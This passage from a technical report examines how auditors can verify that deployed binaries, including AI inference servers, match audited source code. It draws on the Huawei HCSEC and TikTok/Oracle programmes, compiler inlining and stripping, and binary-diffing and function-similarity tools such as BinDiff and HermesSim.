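Results improved quickly after that. The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2020 report recorded that HCSEC had verified equivalence for eight product builds, which gave confidence that its staff had inspected those specific products. But each match was still the result of a "bespoke project" for the UK, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei would keep it up. The Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) also records that eight product builds met the standard during 2020, but does not state whether they were the same eight. Huawei had by then committed to equivalence, from December 2020, for all official releases of the network products it sold in the UK, but this was too late for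 that report to show any results.

The programme's purpose was already shrinking. In July 2020, after the United States tightened its sanctions, the NCSC advised British operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because the NCSC might no longer be able to give enough assurance about them. The government has since closed the committee and replaced it with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", as TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reported.

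### Faithful builds of bad code

The Board also warned in 2019 that a link between source and binary "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security". The software for Huawei's 4G base station shows what it meant. C programs often copy data with a function called memcpy, which doesn't check whether the destination has room. Safer versions take the size of the destination as an extra input and refuse to write past its end. HCSEC examined the binary on a circuit board that handled untrusted traffic and found more than 600 direct calls to unsafe functions of this type, about 11% of the total. In the source it found lines like this one:

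```c
#define SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy(dest, destMax, src, count) memcpy(dest, src, count)
```

The line makes the compiler replace every call to the "safe" function with the ordinary memcpy and discard destMax, the size limit. A reviewer who reads only the calls would think the program checks its limits. The product would still have passed a check that its binary exactly matched a rebuild from source. The same software appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

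### Oracle and the TikTok app

TikTok's plan, known as Project Texas, came out of talks with the American government about a national security agreement. Platformer's *A visit to TikTok's transparency center* put its cost at $1.5 billion. Most of the money was for moving American users' data to the United States and controlling access to it, but the plan also covered the app's code. In *Protecting U.S. National Security Interests*, an account of progress up to January 2024, TikTok promised that Oracle would review all of the app's source code, using software or human reviewers, then compile the app and deliver it to the app stores. This would give an unbroken chain of custody from the inspected code to the published file.

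The government had not signed the agreement at that point, and TikTok said it was carrying out the plan voluntarily. In January 2026 a new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, became responsible for securing the American app. Its founding statement describes a smaller role for Oracle.

| Step | Proposed | Reported as done by January 2024 | Joint venture's statement, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
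| Inspect the app's source | Oracle reviews all of it | Inspection centre opened in January 2023; Oracle began reviewing the full source in July 2023 | The venture reviews and validates source continuously, "assisted by" Oracle |
| Compile the app | Oracle | Not listed | Not mentioned |
| Deliver it to the app stores | Oracle | Not listed | Not mentioned |
| Check the recommendation system | Third parties inspect and validate its code | Not listed | The venture retrains, tests and updates it; Oracle's cloud hosts it |

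Oracle may have compiled the app at some stage, but TikTok's timeline and the joint venture's statement don't include that claim. If TikTok's own engineers still compile the app, Oracle's review has the same gap that HCSEC spent a decade trying to close.

In May 2026 Senator Edward Markey (2026) wrote to Oracle's chief executives that the company had refused repeated requests to brief his staff. He doubted that source review could reliably detect manipulation of the algorithm, especially if someone hid malicious code in an urgent security patch. He asked whether Oracle's own employees would review any code, whether Oracle would check that the joint venture had completed its review, and whether anyone had finished reviewing the code that TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, had originally licensed to the venture. He did not ask directly who compiles the app, though he did ask about any other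 safeguards that Oracle oversees.

In 2023, Platformer quoted a broader objection from Klon Kitchen, a researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, who compared TikTok's approach with Huawei's in Britain. Kitchen argued that reviewers cannot keep up with a very large and frequently updated body of code, and would depend on TikTok to disclose every change. The argument about volume is strong, but the one about disclosure is weaker if Oracle really does compile the app, because a change that TikTok withheld from Oracle would not be in the finished file. Oracle could also find every altered line itself by comparing each new version of the source with the last.

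### Testing a build or replacing it

HCSEC tested Huawei's build, whereas Oracle was to compile TikTok's software itself. An auditor who compiles the software knows which source went in, even if the tools may produce different bytes every time. There is no second binary to match, so the auditor doesn't need the supplier's build to be reproducible, the problem on which HCSEC spent most of its effort. This would be a considerable advantage for CUDA code, where nvcc can change a library's hash even when the source is unchanged.

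It still requires an orderly build. The auditor needs the complete source, the build scripts, and licences for any proprietary tools, and has to make them work on a clean machine. HCSEC could not easily recreate many of Huawei's build environments, so it would also have struggled to compile those products for release. A corrupted compiler is also just as dangerous on the auditor's machine as on the supplier's.

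If Oracle compiles the TikTok app, everyone else has to trust Oracle about what went into it, unless the build is reproducible and a second party can check it. Oracle is not a neutral party, since it hosts the joint venture's data and owns 15% of the company. When HCSEC found a match, by contrast, a second laboratory with the same source could in principle have repeated the work.

The method also suits a phone app better than a model server. Oracle would upload the finished app to Apple's and Google's stores, and researchers could download the same file and hash it. An inference server has no such public copy, so outsiders can't check which file the operator installed. TikTok's plan addressed this for its own servers by putting them in Oracle's cloud, where only code that had passed Oracle's review was supposed to run. A model operator would have to give an outsider similar control over its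 machines, or use remote attestation.

### A server that changes every week

HCSEC had 39 staff at the end of 2019 and completed 42 product evaluations that year, enough to examine each relevant product at least once every two years. An inference server with weekly releases would go through about 104 versions in that time. The comparison is a little unfair because an evaluation takes far more work than a rebuild, but HCSEC had also verified only eight builds after years of trying. HCSEC also had to deal with variants. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators ran five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and HCSEC had to analyse a different body of code for each operator. An AI company that runs its models on several types of GPU could easily have as many versions of its server.

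The auditor would have to automate nearly everything to test such a server HCSEC's way. The operator's normal release process would need to start each build on a clean machine, lock every dependency and send the auditor the source and build record along with the binary. The auditor's system would rebuild each release, compare the binaries and discard differences that somebody had already explained, so people would examine only new ones. If explaining those took more than a week, the next release would arrive first and a backlog would build up. The comparison can run after release, so it need not delay the operator, but an altered server could then answer users for days before anyone noticed. That may be acceptable against Cankaya's covert adversary, who complies when detection is likely, but much less so if a few days of altered output could do serious harm.

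If the auditor compiles the server instead, the auditor has to take part in every release. The auditor has to finish the build on time, and the operator then has to test that binary for speed and accuracy, because it will be the one serving users. The auditor would also need to generate in advance any GPU code that the server normally compiles at startup, or leave that code out of the check.

Urgent patches are the hardest case because an operator can't leave a serious vulnerability open while somebody reads the fix, which is why Markey singled them out. Even a patch made in good faith can weaken security. When Huawei repaired critical flaws in its broadband equipment in 2019, it added a command that switched off other protections. A workable rule would have the auditor compile an urgent patch immediately, read the changed lines within a few days, and require the operator to withdraw the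 release if the review is late. Malicious code could still run for those few days, but the auditor would have the exact source code that produced it.

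## How compilers change code: optimisation, inlining and stripped symbols

When a rebuild produces different bytes, the auditor has to compare the two programs in smaller pieces, and the obvious way is function by function. This is difficult because compilers rarely turn each source function into exactly one function in the binary. Moving code across function boundaries is one of the best ways to make it faster. An auditor therefore needs to know how much a binary built from the audited source can differ from it before treating a difference as suspicious.

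### One pair of functions, compiled three ways

Suppose a program contains these two functions in separate files:

```c
/* scale.c */
int scale(int x, int mode) {
    if (mode == 0)
        return x;
    return x * 3;
}

/* total.c */
int scale(int x, int mode);

int total(const int *a) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < 4; i++)
        sum += scale(a[i], 1);
    return sum;
}
```

At `-O0` the binary follows the source closely. It has two functions, and `total` runs a loop that calls `scale` four times. Each call compares `mode` with 0, although `mode` is always 1.

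At -O3 the compiler can detect that the loop always runs four times. It will usually unroll the loop, which means writing out the body four times and removing the counter. The four calls to scale remain because the compiler handles one file at a time, and total.c only declares scale, so the compiler has no function body to copy in.

Link-time optimisation removes this limit by postponing part of the work until the linker has all the files together. The compiler can now inline scale into total. Inside each copy mode is the constant 1, so the compiler evaluates the test "mode == 0" in advance (constant folding) and deletes the branch that can never run (dead-code elimination). If nothing else in the program calls scale, the separate function goes too. What remains is machine code for something like this:

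```c
int total(const int *a) {
    return 3 * (a[0] + a[1] + a[2] + a[3]);
}
```

The compiler has removed the loop, the branch and the calls. Even the number 3 may be missing, since a compiler can triple x with a single lea instruction that adds x to 2x. The binary still does what the source code specifies, but a tool that looks for two functions, a loop and a call will not find them.

Deleting one function can also allow others to be deleted. The documentation of LLVM, the compiler project that includes clang, gives an example with four small functions. One of them, foo2, sets a variable to −1, but nothing calls it. The optimiser cannot delete foo2 until the linker confirms that no other file calls it. Once foo2 is gone, the variable can never be negative, so the optimiser also deletes foo3, which runs only when the variable is negative. Only foo3 called foo4, so foo4 is then unused.

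In *Question about the example of link time optimization*, a user who ran the documented commands reported that foo4 was still in the finished program. The likely reason is that clang had compiled foo4's file without link-time optimisation, and the linker removes unused functions from such files only when its own dead-code removal is turned on. A binary built faithfully from the audited source can therefore contain functions that nothing calls. The example also shows that a small edit can affect other functions in the binary, since one new call to foo2 would bring back the code of foo3 as well.

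### How a compiler decides what to inline

LLVM decides separately for each call whether to inline the function. It estimates an "inline cost", which mostly reflects the extra code inlining would add, and inlines the function if the estimate is below a threshold, 225 by default. In LLVM's *InlineCost.cpp*, the source file for this estimate, an ordinary instruction adds 5 and a call inside the function adds another 25. By these figures alone, a function with 30 ordinary instructions and two calls totals 200, so the compiler inlines it. A third call raises the total to 225, which is no longer below the threshold. Adding one logging call can thus stop the compiler from inlining a function anywhere, which changes the machine code of every caller.

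The threshold depends on the circumstances. The table combines values from that file with those that LLVM documents for particular optimisation settings.

| Circumstance | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Default | 225 |
| Strongest optimisation for speed (-O3) | 250 |
| The programmer marked the function "inline" | 325 |
| Measurements show that the call runs very often | 3,000 |
| The call rarely runs | 45 |
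| Optimisation for small size (-Os) | 50 |
| Optimisation for the smallest size (-Oz) | 5 |

Profile-guided optimisation changes a binary so much because a different trial run can move a call from one category to the other, which switches its inlining threshold between 45 and 3,000.

*A Deep Dive into Function Inlining and its Security Implications* (Abusabha, Uhm and colleagues, 2025) describes the rest of the process. The compiler works upwards through the call graph, so a function may already contain several others when the compiler considers inlining it. Constant arguments lower the cost, because the compiler doesn't count code that they prevent from running. If a function is private to its file and only one call to it remains, the cost starts at −15,000, which makes inlining almost certain. The compiler never inlines some calls, including those whose target the program computes while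 running.

Programmers can also mark a function "always_inline" to force inlining. The compiler still inlines most of these functions at -O0 or with the option -fno-inline, so an auditor who asks for a special build without inlining will get one that still has a little inlining.

According to *1-to-1 or 1-to-n?* (Jia, Fan and colleagues, 2021), GCC instead ranks calls by expected benefit and inlines them in that order until it has used up a budget for code growth. Whether it inlines a function can therefore depend on unrelated functions competing for the same budget. GCC also inlines private functions that have a single caller, whatever their size. In the Binutils package, it inlined a function of 19,083 lines into one of fewer than ten.

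### How much inlining real programs contain

*N2NMatcher* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026) has the most detailed measurements. It covers 84 executables from 28 open-source projects, each built with link-time optimisation using nine compiler versions and four optimisation levels (-O0 to -O3). This gave 3,024 binaries for 64-bit PC processors. The researchers used debugging data, which linked each machine instruction to a source line, to work out which source functions each binary function contained.

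At -O0, only 0.08% of binary functions compiled with Clang and 0.35% of those compiled with GCC combined several source functions. At -O3, the shares were more than 62% for Clang and 64.71% for GCC. Binaries also had far fewer functions at -O3, with the GCC average falling from 697 to 372. These changes also altered call graphs. When Jia and colleagues compared builds of the same program at different optimisation levels, the number of functions or calls differed in 97.64% of cases.

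They then sampled 1,000 pairs of binaries in each of three settings and looked for each function's counterpart in the other build. An exact counterpart contains the same set of source functions, while a partial one shares some of them.

| Difference between the two builds | Exact counterpart | Partial counterpart only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | 56.8% | 33.5% | 9.7% |
| Optimisation level | 39.9% | 46.3% | 13.8% |
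| Both | 30.2% | 53.3% | 16.5% |

Code in the last column may still be present in the binary, because an optimiser can rewrite a small function so thoroughly that the debugging data no longer links it to its source. Even an exact counterpart may behave differently, because the test compares only where the code came from.

These figures apply to someone who does not know how the operator built the program. An auditor with a good build record can use the same compiler and optimisation level, and should find many more exact counterparts, though the study did not sample this case. The 56.8% figure is a reason not to compile the reference build with whatever compiler is available.

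Groups of functions match across builds better than single functions do. Among the functions that Jia and colleagues could trace to source, 42.67% came from source functions that no tested build had inlined into another. They treated these functions as boundaries and grouped each with the functions it calls, down to the next boundary. About 72% of the resulting groups had an exact counterpart in the other build. This test was easier than the one for single functions because it ignored source functions found in only one of the two binaries. It also used debugging data that a deployed binary will probably lack. Grouping is still a sensible fallback for an auditor when single functions do not match.

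The newest compilers in the study are Clang 7 and GCC 8.2, both from 2018, and LLVM has since reached version 22. At least Clang's inlining at -O1 has changed. In the 2021 study, which also used Clang 7, Clang at -O1 inlined little beyond what programmers had forced it to inline. Abusabha and colleagues used a later LLVM and found about as much inlining at -O1 as at -O3. They also found that LLVM's behaviour varied less between versions than GCC's, so the Clang results for high optimisation levels probably apply to newer versions better than the GCC results do.

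Abusabha and colleagues instead measured the share of a program's functions that the compiler inlined in at least one place. With ordinary settings from -O1 to -O3, the average was about 33% and the maximum 66.67%. The highest ratio they reached was 79.64%, in the coreutils package of basic Linux commands, using link-time optimisation and an inlining threshold of 200,000. That threshold is nearly 900 times the default, so the result better indicates what someone could do on purpose than what an auditor will usually find. The ratio also depends heavily on the program. With ordinary settings, coreutils had the highest ratios and the web server nginx mostly had the lowest.

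None of these studies included an inference server. The closest comparison may be the web browser Chromium, another large C++ program whose developers care about speed. In the 2021 study, 57.9% of the functions in Chromium's release build contained code from more than one source function.

### What inlining does to matching tools

Inlining does most harm to tools that match one source function to one binary function. In a 2021 study, Jia and colleagues tested CodeCMR, which searches for the source function behind a given binary function. They used only source functions that produced a binary function at every compiler setting, and separated those that had other functions inlined into them from those that did not. This removes much of the effect of other optimisations, though the two groups still contain different functions. CodeCMR did only slightly worse at -O3 than at -O0 on functions without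 inlining, but on functions with inlining, the share whose correct source ranked first fell by about 30 percentage points.

The correct source ranked first nearly 80% of the time when the inlined code was shorter than the original function, but never when it was longer. The inlined functions themselves were even harder to find, with average similarity scores of about 10% or less. SAFE, a tool that compares binary functions with each other, lost more than 40% of its similarity score across optimisation levels with inlining and about 20% without it.

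The scores fall because the inlined code is surrounded by other code. For example, GCC copied do_free_upto, an OpenSSL function with a known vulnerability, into five other functions of the same binary. In *Cross-Inlining Binary Function Similarity Detection*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2024) used existing tools to compare the original with two of those functions, and every score was below 50%. An auditor has the same difficulty recognising each copy, and needs to check all of them because somebody who edits the binary directly could change only one.

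Abusabha and colleagues found that inlining hurts similarity tools much more when they search for a function, as an auditor with a stripped binary must, than when they compare two given functions. When six tools judged whether pairs of functions matched, ordinary inlining lowered the average F1 score, which combines missed and false matches, by only 3.6%. When four tools searched for 12 vulnerable functions among roughly 13,000, inlining lowered the ranking score by an average of 69%. Twelve functions is a small sample, but the difference makes sense. A modest fall in similarity may not change a yes-or-no answer, but in a search it can let hundreds of wrong candidates rank above the right one.

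Newer matchers take inlining into account, for example by comparing one binary function with several source functions at once.

### Stripped names and lost boundaries

Stripping removes labels from a binary without changing its machine code. The GNU manual page *strip(1)* describes several degrees of stripping. The option --strip-debug removes only debugging data, such as the table that links instructions to source lines, and keeps function names. The option --strip-all also removes the ordinary symbol table, including the names of internal functions.

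Stripping does not remove names that other files need at run time. *Stripping shared libraries* explains that a shared library lists the names of its exported functions in a separate table, .dynsym, which --strip-all does not touch. A compiled Python extension such as vLLM's _C.abi3.so must export at least the function that Python calls to load it. The names of functions that the binary imports from other shared libraries remain for the same reason, so the call to strcmp in Miyani's backdoor would still be identifiable by name. Text that the program uses, such as error messages, also remains, and a distinctive message can identify the function that prints it.

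An operator who strips its binaries may still have the removed data, since the manual recommends saving debugging data in a separate file first. An auditor should ask for that file, which can save days of work. But the operator made it, and a dishonest operator could give a malicious function an innocent name. The auditor can use the file to find likely matches, but then has to check the code.

Without symbols, even the boundaries between functions are uncertain. A disassembler, the tool that turns bytes back into assembly language, has to work out where each function starts. One method is to begin at the program's entry point and follow every call. This misses functions that the program reaches only through computed addresses, so tools add rules of thumb, and these cause errors of their own. A 2020 survey of disassemblers, also titled *SoK* (for "systematisation of knowledge"), gives the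 main causes:

- **Tail calls.** If a function's last act is to call another, the compiler may use a plain jump. The tool must then guess whether a jump leads to a new function or to another part of the same one.
- **Functions that never return.** Code after a call to a function such as exit may belong to the next function. A tool that expects exit to return will join the two.
- **Pattern matching.** Some tools look for byte sequences that often begin a function, and the same sequences also occur elsewhere.

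Exception-handling data is better evidence of where functions start. C++ programs need it to recover from errors while running, so it survives stripping, and it records where blocks of code begin. The compiler sometimes splits a function into two blocks, so the start of a block isn't always the start of a function. But *Towards Optimal Use of Exception Handling Information for Function Detection* (2021) shows that tools can reduce accuracy by guessing at additional starts. When the disassembler Ghidra applied its tail-call rule after using this data, it found 16 more true function starts and 97,339 false ones. With another tool, angr, pattern matching added 8 true starts but cut the number of binaries with perfect results from 845 to 13.

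Optimisation makes disassembly harder too. *Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries* (2025) reports errors in many more binaries at -O3 than at -O0, and every disassembler that works by following calls and jumps made some. Among these, angr did best overall, while Ghidra tended to make more errors in the binaries where it made any. No tool of this kind is reliable enough to use alone, so it is worth running two and examining where they disagree.

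A wrong function boundary affects every later step of matching. If a tool reports a false start halfway through a function, the function is split into two fragments, each with half the control-flow graph, and neither looks much like the original. The call graph also gains a node that does not exist in the source. If the matcher pairs functions one to one, a fragment may take another function's counterpart. Many matchers use a function's neighbours in the call graph as evidence, so the error can also cause them to match its callers incorrectly. A missed start joins two functions into one, which looks just like inlining.

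An auditor with a reference build from the same toolchain can strip it the same way as the deployed binary and analyse both with the same disassembler. The disassembler will then make many of the same mistakes on both, so those mistakes are less likely to distort the comparison. An auditor who compares a binary directly with source code does not have this protection.

### Templates, Rust and processor-specific code

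The studies above mostly used ordinary C and C++ programs. Inference software has features that probably make matching harder, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

C++ templates have the opposite effect to inlining, because one source function can become several in the binary. A template is a pattern from which the compiler generates a separate function for each type of data. A routine that multiplies matrices may appear once in the source and four times in the binary, for 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit numbers and for bfloat16, a format common in machine learning. The definition of an accounted-for function allows several binary functions to match the same source function, but a tool that permits only one-to-one matches will leave three of the four unexplained. Some linkers also merge functions whose machine code is identical, even if they came from different source. Template code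 normally sits in header files, which the compiler includes in every file that uses them, so it can be inlined widely without link-time optimisation.

Rust, the language of vLLM's newer frontend, also generates a separate copy of a generic function for each type it is used with. Its standard compiler uses LLVM, so inlining works similarly. Rust programs usually include their libraries in the executable instead of loading them as separate files. The binary therefore contains a lot of library code, and stripping removes most of the names that would identify it. However, Rust's crash messages include the source file and line number by default, and these are ordinary text that survives stripping.

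Numerical libraries also contain several versions of the same routine for different processors. PyTorch compiles some source files more than once, for example with and without AVX-512, a set of instructions that process 512 bits at a time. llama.cpp can build several versions of its CPU code and load the most suitable one at startup. Each version may unroll its loops differently and use different instructions. Inlining can also differ, because LLVM checks that two functions have compatible processor settings before inlining one into the other.

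The program selects one of these versions while it runs, often through a stored address, so the call graph may not show a call to any of them. Testing the server on one machine will normally run only the version for that machine's processor. An auditor has to match every version in the file, including those the operator's current machines never use, because a change of hardware could cause one of them to run without any change to the binary.

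## Comparing the deployed binary with a rebuilt reference, function by function

When an auditor can compile the audited source but can't reproduce the operator's bytes, the deployed binary and the reference build should still contain mostly the same functions, often at different addresses. The auditor then pairs each function in the deployed binary with its counterpart in the reference build, sets aside the identical pairs and examines the rest. If two libraries differ only because nvcc generated a new internal name, for example, their CPU functions should all be the same. If the two builds used different compilers, thousands of functions may differ, so the auditor should find out which toolchain the operator used before comparing functions.

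### Identifying the toolchain

The operator's build record is the best evidence of how the binary was built. If there is no record, the binary may still contain the compiler's name. Sourceware's *Absence of compiled code* lists three places where the checking tool annocheck looks for it: notes that some compilers leave in the file, the debugging data, and a section called .comment, which usually survives stripping. The option --enable-built-by prints the result, according to Red Hat's *Using annocheck extra tools*. But anyone can edit the .comment section, as *Identifying Compiler and Optimization Options* points out, and it does not give the optimisation settings.

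The machine code is harder to disguise because each compiler leaves characteristic patterns in it. Kim, Genkin and Leach (2023), in *Revisiting Lightweight Compiler Provenance Recovery on ARM Binaries*, counted how often a binary used each register to read or write a value, and gave more weight to types of instruction found in few binaries. A simple linear classifier using these features identified the compiler configuration of ARM binaries with over 99% accuracy. A neural network did about as well but took 3,826 times as long to classify a file. Their method adapts *DIComP* (2022), which identified the compiler family perfectly on 64-bit PC binaries. *DIComP* also reports that code has twice as many basic blocks (the nodes of a control-flow graph) at -O0 as at -O3. Results are a little lower for unusual toolchains, with *Bridging the PLC Binary Analysis Gap* (2025) reporting about 92% for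 programs that run industrial controllers.

All these classifiers choose from a short list. None of the 17 studies that Kim and colleagues compare, including their own, distinguished more than four compiler families or six versions. The version is harder to identify than the family, and *Compiler Provenance Recovery for Multi-CPU Architectures Using a Centrifuge Mechanism* (2022) notes that one early tool struggled with it. *Improving Security Tasks Using Compiler Provenance Information Recovered At the Binary-Level* (Du, Alrawi and colleagues) reports that it is even possible to identify individual optimisation steps applied to a function. The auditor can also look for simple clues, such as AVX-512 instructions throughout a program, which suggest that it was compiled for one particular kind of processor.

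Parts of a single file may also have been compiled at different optimisation levels. *Source-Free Detection and Impact Analysis of Compiler Optimization Problems in Mobile Applications* (2026) reports that this is typical of the compiled libraries in phone apps, and therefore classifies them in small chunks. It is probably also true of a model server that includes other projects' prebuilt code.

The auditor can settle the remaining doubts by trial and error, compiling the audited source with each plausible version and setting and keeping the build that has the most functions identical to the operator's. This also exposes a false compiler comment, because a reference build from the wrong compiler will match badly. Kim and colleagues describe a similar earlier system that identified the toolchain, compiled the source as similarly as possible, and then compared the two binaries.

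*ReGraph* (2025) indicates how much the toolchain affects similarity scores. It took functions compiled at -O0 and versions compiled from the same source at -O3, some for other processors, translated both into a common intermediate form, and then optimised and recompiled them in the same way. This raised the similarity scores from BinDiff, a widely used comparison tool, by 74% on average. Building the reference with the right toolchain is simpler, but this method is a useful fallback if the operator's compiler is unavailable.

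### Pairing functions with BinDiff

BinDiff came from the company zynamics, now part of Google, and is open source. It needs a disassembler to recover the functions, control-flow graphs and call graph of each file. zynamics' *BinDiff Manual* describes what happens next:

1. BinDiff calculates one attribute, such as a hash of the bytes, for every function in both files.
2. If a value occurs exactly once in each file, BinDiff pairs the two functions. If several functions share a value, it tries to separate them with the next attribute.
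3. For each new pair, it looks at the functions that call them and the functions they call, and tries to pair those.
4. When it finds no more pairs, it starts again on the unmatched functions with a weaker attribute.

The order of the attributes is important because an early mistake can spread to neighbouring functions. These are some of them, with the manual's own ratings:

| Attribute | What has to agree | Quality of match |
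|---|---|---|
| Byte hash | Every byte of the function | Very good |
| Name | The function's real name, if the file still has it | Very good |
| Control-flow structure | The arrangement of blocks and jumps | Good |
| Instruction product | The types of instruction and how many there are of each | Good |
| Strings | All the text that the function refers to | Medium |
| Loops | The number of loops | Poor |
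| Call order | The position of the call inside a caller that already has a match | Very poor |

BinDiff uses an instruction product to compare functions regardless of instruction order. It assigns a prime number to each type of instruction and multiplies together the primes for all the instructions in a function. If lea is 2, mov is 3 and ret is 5, a function with one lea, two movs and one ret has the product 2 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 90, whatever their order. No other combination of instructions gives 90. Partly for this reason, BinDiff copes well with reordered instructions and swapped registers, as *Unleashing the Hidden Power of Compiler Optimization on Binary Code Difference* (2021) notes.

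Step 3 lets BinDiff match functions on weak evidence by narrowing the candidates. In Miyani's toy game, start calls either beginner or advance. If start also printed a welcome message found nowhere else, BinDiff could pair the two copies of start by that message. In a large program, beginner might resemble dozens of other functions, but BinDiff would then have to choose only between the two that start calls, and even the number of loops could be enough to tell them apart. If the deployed copy contains Miyani's backdoor, start will have an extra branch and a call to strcmp, so BinDiff would report that start's structure has changed and that it calls a function with no counterpart in the reference.

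BinDiff gives each pair of functions a similarity score between 0 and 1. Half of the score depends on the shape of the control-flow graph, about 25% on the share of jumps that match, 15% on the share of blocks and 10% on the share of instructions. BinDiff then multiplies the result by a confidence score for the rules that produced the match.

This score ignores operands, the values and addresses that instructions work on, and counts two instructions as equal if they are of the same type. If somebody changed the toy game's level limit from 5 to 50, the function would still score 1. A similar change in a model server could alter a limit used in choosing tokens. BinDiff has a code for reporting changed operands, but the manual lists it as "not yet implemented".

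The auditor therefore has to compare the operands separately. Comparing raw bytes is unreliable because a call instruction stores the distance to its target, so one longer function can change the bytes of many others that are otherwise the same. It is better to replace each address with a label for the matched function or data it points to, keep all other constants, and then compare complete instructions. Many research tools replace those constants too, but a June 2026 survey of AI methods for analysing binaries, also titled *SoK*, warns that such simplification can erase evidence that another task needs. The auditor also has to check the data itself. Compilers usually store floating-point constants outside the function, so an altered sampling temperature might not change any instructions.

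The manual's worked example uses BinDiff to compare a Windows file-sharing driver before and after a security patch, and finds three changed functions. In one, the patch replaced ordinary subtraction with calls to a function that prevents the result from dropping below zero. The example is close to what an auditor hopes for, because nearly all the code was the same in both files, which made the change easy to find.

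BinDiff does worse when the files differ more. *Improved Algorithm for the Network Alignment Problem with Application to Binary Diffing* (2021) found that BinDiff and Diaphora, a related tool that pairs the most similar functions first, worked well on simple cases but poorly on difficult ones. Both tools choose pairs one at a time, so they may be unable to undo an early mistake. *Binary Diffing as a Network Alignment Problem via Belief Propagation* (2021) introduced QBinDiff, which considers all the pairs together and looks for the set in which both the functions and the calls between them agree best. QBinDiff generally found more of the correct pairs.

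QBinDiff tries to give every function a partner, even an unlikely one, because people who compare binaries usually prefer a few wrong matches to missing a right one. An auditor should prefer to miss a right match, because a wrong one can pair a planted function with something harmless and keep it off the list of unmatched functions, where it would be easy to notice.

### Turning functions into vectors

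Learned methods were designed to match functions whose structure differs between the two binaries. A model turns each function into a vector, a list of numbers. Training on many functions compiled in different ways adjusts the model until versions of the same source function have similar vectors and unrelated functions do not.

The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction:

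cosine similarity of a and b = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. Suppose a function in the reference build has the vector (2, 1, 2), and two functions in the deployed binary have (2, 2, 1) and (1, −2, 2). All three vectors have length 3. The first comparison gives (4 + 2 + 2) / 9 = 0.89 and the second gives (2 − 2 + 4) / 9 = 0.44, so the first function is the better candidate. Real vectors contain many more numbers, but the same calculation still takes very little time. An auditor can calculate the vectors of a reference build once and reuse them.

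The call graph also helps with matching. *BinSAFE* (Capozzi, Laurenzi and colleagues) starts with the pair of functions whose vectors are most similar, then matches their neighbours in the call graph and continues outwards. It stops when the best remaining similarity falls below a threshold, so some functions may stay unmatched. For an audit, this is better than matching every function. *Pretraining on Call Graphs* (2026) instead adds information about each function's callees to that function's vector.

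The models differ mainly in their input. Many treat a function as text, with instructions in place of words. Asm2Vec borrows a technique for learning the meanings of words from their neighbours, SAFE reads the instructions in sequence, and Trex uses a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. *Code is not Natural Language* (He, Weng and Chen, 2023) argues that this makes learning harder than necessary. A compiler can swap two independent instructions, insert one at the beginning or choose another register without changing what the function does. A sequence model receives a different input each time and has to learn from examples that the change is harmless.

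HermesSim removes many of these differences before learning begins. It first represents the instructions as a graph whose links show which values each instruction uses and which operations must happen in a fixed order. Next it splits each instruction into its operation and the values it works on. It then deletes registers and temporary storage, and links the operation that produces a value directly to the one that uses it. A graph neural network, which repeatedly combines information from linked nodes, turns the resulting graph into a vector.

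He and colleagues tested this by taking a compiled function and searching for its counterpart produced by a different compiler, compiler version or optimisation level for the same type of PC processor. With the graph, the right function ranked first against 100 wrong candidates 75.6% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the best earlier representation they tried. With 10,000 wrong candidates, which is closer to the number of functions in a real server program, the figures were 48.1% and 39.0%. So the graph helps, but a search through a whole program still puts the wrong function first about half the time.

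Simpler models sometimes do as well as or better than more elaborate ones. *SoK* cites a re-evaluation in which BERT, a standard language-processing model, matched or beat several models designed specially for binaries. *Is Function Similarity Over-Engineered?* (2024) compared REFuSe, a fairly simple network that works on a function's raw bytes, with BSim, the similarity search built into the disassembler Ghidra. REFuSe scored higher on all five datasets. According to Quarkslab's *bsim explained once and for all*, BSim runs each function through Ghidra's decompiler before comparing features by cosine similarity.

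### Nine methods on five datasets

Researchers usually test their models on their own selection of programs, so published results are hard to compare. *SoK* found that two packages, coreutils and OpenSSL, account for about a third of the software mentions in the studies it examined. It also warns that the same library code can appear in both the training and test data, which makes a model look better than it is.

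Fan, Won and colleagues (2026), in *EXHIB*, published in April, tried to provide a fairer comparison. They tested nine methods on five datasets and kept code from the same project out of both training and testing:

- **Standard.** 1.6 million functions from 181 open-source libraries, compiled for three types of processor with eight compiler versions and five optimisation levels.
- **Firmware.** 19,794 functions from the software of small hardware devices, compiled with 15 versions of an ARM compiler.
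- **Malware.** 6,225 functions from malware whose source is public.
- **Obfuscated.** 139,045 functions, which three tools had deliberately made harder to read without changing what they do.
- **Semantic.** 4,165 functions from a programming contest, in which different people had written their own solutions to the same problems.

The main measure is AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching pair. Suppose two matching pairs score 0.9 and 0.6, and two non-matching pairs score 0.7 and 0.2. The matching pair scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

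Fan and colleagues report that AUC was generally 10 to 20% lower on firmware than on the standard dataset, 5 to 10% lower on obfuscated code and 20 to 30% lower on independent implementations. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a drop on firmware of only 0.05 to 0.10. Both figures are roughly right, because the drop depends on the test. Averaged over the nine methods, AUC on firmware dropped by 0.12 when only the optimisation level differed and by 0.06 when only the compiler version did.

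| Method | Standard: version differs | Standard: optimisation differs | Standard: compiler, version and optimisation differ | Firmware: optimisation differs | Obfuscated | Independent implementations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCatalog | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| FunctionSimSearch | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Asm2Vec | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
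| Massarelli et al. | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Gemini | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| SAFE | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
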